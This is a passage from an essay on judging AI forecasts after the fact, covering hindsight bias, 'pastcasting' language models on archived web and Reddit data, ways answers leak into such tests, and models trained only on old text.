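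The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues needs such a rule. They all expect that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they urge companies to pause or slow down. Companies that follow this advice could prevent the predicted event without showing that the forecast was wrong. Suppose the leading developers stop for three months in 2027 and no such AI exists by the end of December. Unless Lifland and colleagues have said what "substantial" means, people will disagree about whether the forecast failed. A rule that adds the length of the pause to the deadline would move it to the end of March 2028.

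## Asking people or language models to forecast the past

A tester can rerun a formula on old data because the formula uses only the data it is given. But many forecasts of AI rest on judgement. Kokotajlo's dates, for example, depend on his estimate of how much AI speeds up programming, and no calculation can recover what he would have estimated in 2019. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, points out in its post *Backtesting with LLMs* that traders have the same problem. They cannot say what they would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote, so their employers judge them on their later returns.

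### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it using a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants read a short account of the war and a list of four ways it could have ended. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

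The group with no information about the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while the group that believed the British had won gave it 57%. Both groups had read the same account, but if the British did win, the higher forecast improves the Brier score from 0.44 to 0.18. Fischhoff also asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the bias remained. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. Most of them overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had occurred.

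People cannot ignore an answer they know, so a pastcast has to use questions whose answers they never learned. A British forecaster probably does not know who won a Canadian by-election in 1997, so she can read the newspapers from that month and give an honest probability. The pastcasting website described earlier works this way.

Forecasting the past works poorly for famous AI milestones. Anyone who knows enough about AI to judge the evidence available in 2021 also knows that ChatGPT came out in 2022. Someone who has never heard of ChatGPT could answer without hindsight, but would know too little about AI to make an informed forecast. Asking about more obscure results helps only a little. A researcher may not remember the best score on a minor translation test in 2023, but she knows that language models improved enormously in those years and will guess high.

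### Pastcasting with a language model

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, and should contain no information about later events. A tester picks a question that was resolved after the cutoff and sets a date before the outcome was known. The model can search an archive of pages saved by that date, then gives a probability, which the tester can score immediately.

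Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *Bench to the Future*, at FutureSearch, with tens of thousands of saved web pages for each question. They report results comparable to those of forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. The first edition had 299 questions according to a later FutureSearch paper, but about 150 according to the company's blog post.

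That later paper, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), describes a second edition with 1,417 questions, mostly about politics, economics, courts and conflicts. FutureSearch asked the questions in October 2025, and they resolved by December. Liptay and colleagues ran four models as agents that did their own research in the archive. They also tested the same models without search, giving them summaries of another system's research instead. The table gives the Brier scores.

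| Model | Own research | Ready-made summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 did much better when it could choose what to read than when it was given ready-made summaries, but this made little difference to the other models. Gemini did best with the summaries, so Opus's lead came from its research. Nobody could separate research from judgement this way with live questions, because the web changes between runs.

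The scores do not show why a forecast failed. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that had proved difficult. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether the archive lacked the crucial page, the model reasoned badly, or something unlikely happened.

FutureSearch values the method mainly for its speed. According to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a live tournament takes months to show whether a change to a forecasting program helped, while a run through about 1,900 old questions takes hours and costs around $2,000. The company has since enlarged the third edition of the question set, BTF-3, to 2,386 questions. Claude Opus 5 has the best score of any single model on BTF-3, 0.120 on a scale that combines yes-or-no and numerical questions.

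### Reading old Reddit posts

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive, made up of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Its 216 questions come from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Nine fairly small models answered each question twice, once from memory and once after searching posts from before a set date. That date was the last day of the archive for most questions and the day before betting closed for the rest.

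| Model | Brier score from memory | Brier score with Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |

Searching improved the scores of eight of the nine models. Several models did no better from memory than someone who answers 50% every time. Searching helped most on sport and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail beforehand. It hurt most on entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a song would be the week's number one. Most songs never reach number one, and a model working from memory usually predicted that the song wouldn't. After reading excited posts by fans, the same model often predicted that it would.

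Ye and colleagues chose questions in a way that favours searching. They had a language model that knew each outcome search the archive for evidence supporting it, and kept only the questions where it found strong evidence. A forecaster at the time could not have known which questions those would be, so the gain is probably larger than she could have expected from reading Reddit.

They also selected about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, although 83% of the yes-or-no markets they started from had resolved "no". A forecaster who always answered 17%, the original rate of "yes" outcomes, would have a Brier score of 0.14 on the original markets but 0.35 on the selected ones. Balancing the outcomes prevents a model from doing well by always answering "no", but it also penalises forecasts that reflect how often such events happen.

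### How the answer leaks in

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that later information reaches a model in such tests. One is through web pages edited after their stated date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they found a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

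Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured how much this matters. Every two days, they saved search results for 150 questions that were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 questions, with the search services set to return only pages from before the original search date. A language model given the outcomes checked the results for later information. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made forecasts from the same results.

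| Search results | Questions whose answer was nearly stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved at the time | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, repeated later with a date limit | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, repeated later with a date limit | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later with a date limit | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the saved results is mostly false alarms and answers that were already public. With the later Exa results, Gemini was mostly reading the answers, which made it look like a superb forecaster. Exa had no date for 61% of the pages it returned, and its filter let them through.

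Saving the pages in advance prevents this but does not fully control which pages a model sees. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Few people outside China would have looked for it then, but the pandemic has since changed how the search engine ranks results. FutureSearch's archive has a similar weakness. According to FutureSearch, its system sends each query to a live search service and then removes any page that is not in the archive. A current search engine therefore still selects the old text that a model reads. Ye and colleagues avoided live search by ranking the Reddit posts themselves.

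The questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could score that question only because she had died, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that knows the test date can therefore work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set had resolved early like this, and at least 10% in another.

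This problem would be severe for AI milestones. Among questions about whether AI will do something by 2035, the only ones that can be resolved today are those where AI has already done it, so every answer is "yes". Armstrong and Sotala's overdue predictions had the opposite bias, since they could only be failures. To avoid both biases, a tester should use only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early.

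Researchers often have a program write questions from news reports, which can produce questions that nobody would have asked before the event. One data set made this way includes a question about whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that data set are too specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgement. Simple programs that look for patterns in the wording could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

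Finally, a model may have information about events after its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model denied knowing about a meeting between President Biden and President Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place. This could have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The second edition of Bench to the Future has a clearer case. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is a month after the questions resolved, seemed to use later information, and Liptay and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

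Testers can check for such knowledge. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, close to the dates when BTF-3's questions are posed, so FutureSearch quizzed it about five events of that month, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. The model got all five wrong. Its advantage over other models was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, where leaked answers should have helped most. These checks are sensible, but FutureSearch ran them itself, and its own top-ranked system uses Opus 5. The company acknowledges that a model with more recent knowledge may still choose better searches. It also found that models are unreliable about their own cutoffs. Of three models it asked, two gave dates that were off by months and the third never answered.

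### From old questions to new ones

A model can do well on old questions and badly on new ones even if nothing leaks. One reason is that it can copy people's forecasts. Old questions from betting sites come with years of public odds and arguments, which a model may have read in training or may find in the archive. If it repeats the odds, it will match human forecasters without any skill of its own. Tao and colleagues therefore hid search results that showed a question's market price.

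A good score can also come from one lucky assumption. Suppose a test has 100 questions about AI in 2024, and the answer to all of them is "yes" if a new training method works and "no" if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks the method has an even chance of working should answer 50% throughout, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 either way. One who assumes it will work and answers 95% throughout scores 0.0025 if it does and 0.90 if it doesn't, which is worse on average. But if several forecasters bet on different outcomes, one of them will get the best score. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that one event cannot decide every result.

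Developers may also fit a system to the test by keeping every change that improves its score. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and treats live tournaments as the real test of its forecaster. The forecaster placed second among 284 programs in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament and 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of hundreds of open questions. These results are good evidence that skill on old questions carries over to open ones to some extent, but they are for the company's best system, which it had tuned for this work.

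Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on past questions with an archive and a live web search screened for leaks. On the 54 questions that were also on Polymarket, the best three models scored slightly better than the market. In the study by Tao and colleagues, which used only results saved before the outcome, every model did worse than the market, with Brier scores from 0.208 to 0.244 compared with the market's 0.176. Leaks that escaped the screening could explain the difference between the two studies' results, but so could the different questions and models, and 54 questions is a small sample.

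The saved search results still helped. Without them, all the models in Tao's study scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. The choice of search service changed one model's score by as much as 0.043, while the four models in the main comparison differed by only 0.027. A pastcast score therefore depends on the archive as well as the forecaster, and a model with a poor archive may score worse than a well-informed person would have at the time.

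Live results also help test claims of human-level forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. FutureSearch says its newer system is ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench.

### Models that have read only old text

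The strongest language models have recent training cutoffs, so they can forecast only events from the last few months. Forecasting earlier events requires training a model from scratch on old text. The AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed training one on data up to 2019 and asking it to predict events such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

Researchers have already built smaller models of this kind, mostly for finance. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a pair of models for every year from 1999, each trained only on text available by that year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that can follow instructions. The example questions and answers that teach a model to follow instructions can contain information from later years, so the 1999 version learned from examples that used only text from up to 1999.

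Some models have much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one and cites another, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. Others also leave out text that is too old. *NoLBERT* (2025) used only text from 1976 to 1995, partly because words change meaning. For example, "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s, but by the 1990s it usually meant using a computer.

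Dated models can show how much later knowledge inflates a backtest. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models that judge from a headline whether a company's shares will rise. For an old headline, the researchers split the newest model's judgement into two parts:

newest model's signal = dated model's signal + remainder

The dated model had seen only text from before the headline's year, so the remainder reflects what the newest model learned from later text. If the remainder helps to predict how the shares moved next, later knowledge has leaked into the test. The remainder helped a great deal in one family of models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* found only a modest effect in a similar test, and warns that the size of the effect depends on the model and the task.

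### What could a forecaster of 2021 have expected?

People disagree about whether the progress in AI since 2021 was foreseeable from the evidence available at the time. In principle, a dated model could help settle this. A researcher could train a model on text up to the end of 2021, give it an archive from that year, and ask how likely AI was to reach various milestones by 2025. People asked the same question today already know about later developments such as ChatGPT, but the model's training data would not include them.

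The main obstacle is that such models are weak. Each year's DatedGPT model learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The developers of the 1999 model accept that its cutoff date makes it worse than ordinary models. There is much more text from before 2021 than from before 1999, so a 2021 model could be far stronger, but training it would be expensive and few customers would want it.

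Suppose the 2021 model gives a 5% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI system will be able to fix most of the bugs in a set taken from real software. AI systems did reach that point by then. The low probability could mean that the evidence available in 2021 did not support the prediction, or that the model was too weak to interpret that evidence. To help find out which, the researcher could first ask the model several hundred questions about politics, business and science in the same years. If events it gave a 5% chance happened about 5% of the time, its answer about AI would deserve more weight, though it might still forecast technology less well than other subjects, such as elections.

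She would also have to keep her own hindsight out of the test. She knows that research from 2020 on how language models improve with size turned out to be important. If she gives the model an archive with many papers on that subject, rapid progress will look more likely than it did to a typical reader in 2021. Her choice of questions can also reveal later events, since asking about software faults hints that they became a standard test of AI. She could reduce this problem by using questions that people wrote at the time, such as those in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, and by finalizing the archive before she sees any of the model's answers.

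Training a model to reason better can also expose it to newer material. Developers now improve reasoning by rewarding it, often on mathematics and programming problems written after 2021. Whatever the training method, the model would lack what staff at AI companies knew in 2021 but did not publish. At best, its answers would show what a careful reader of public text could have expected.

Today's models already allow a shorter test. FutureSearch estimates that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model on its BTF-3 leaderboard, has a cutoff of about June 2025. A researcher could give it an archive from that month and ask it to forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report for any model released by February 2026. The actual figure was about 12 hours, far above the old trend. The forecast would show whether public text gave readers in mid-2025 reason to expect a break from that trend, although it would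 be only one forecast of one outcome.
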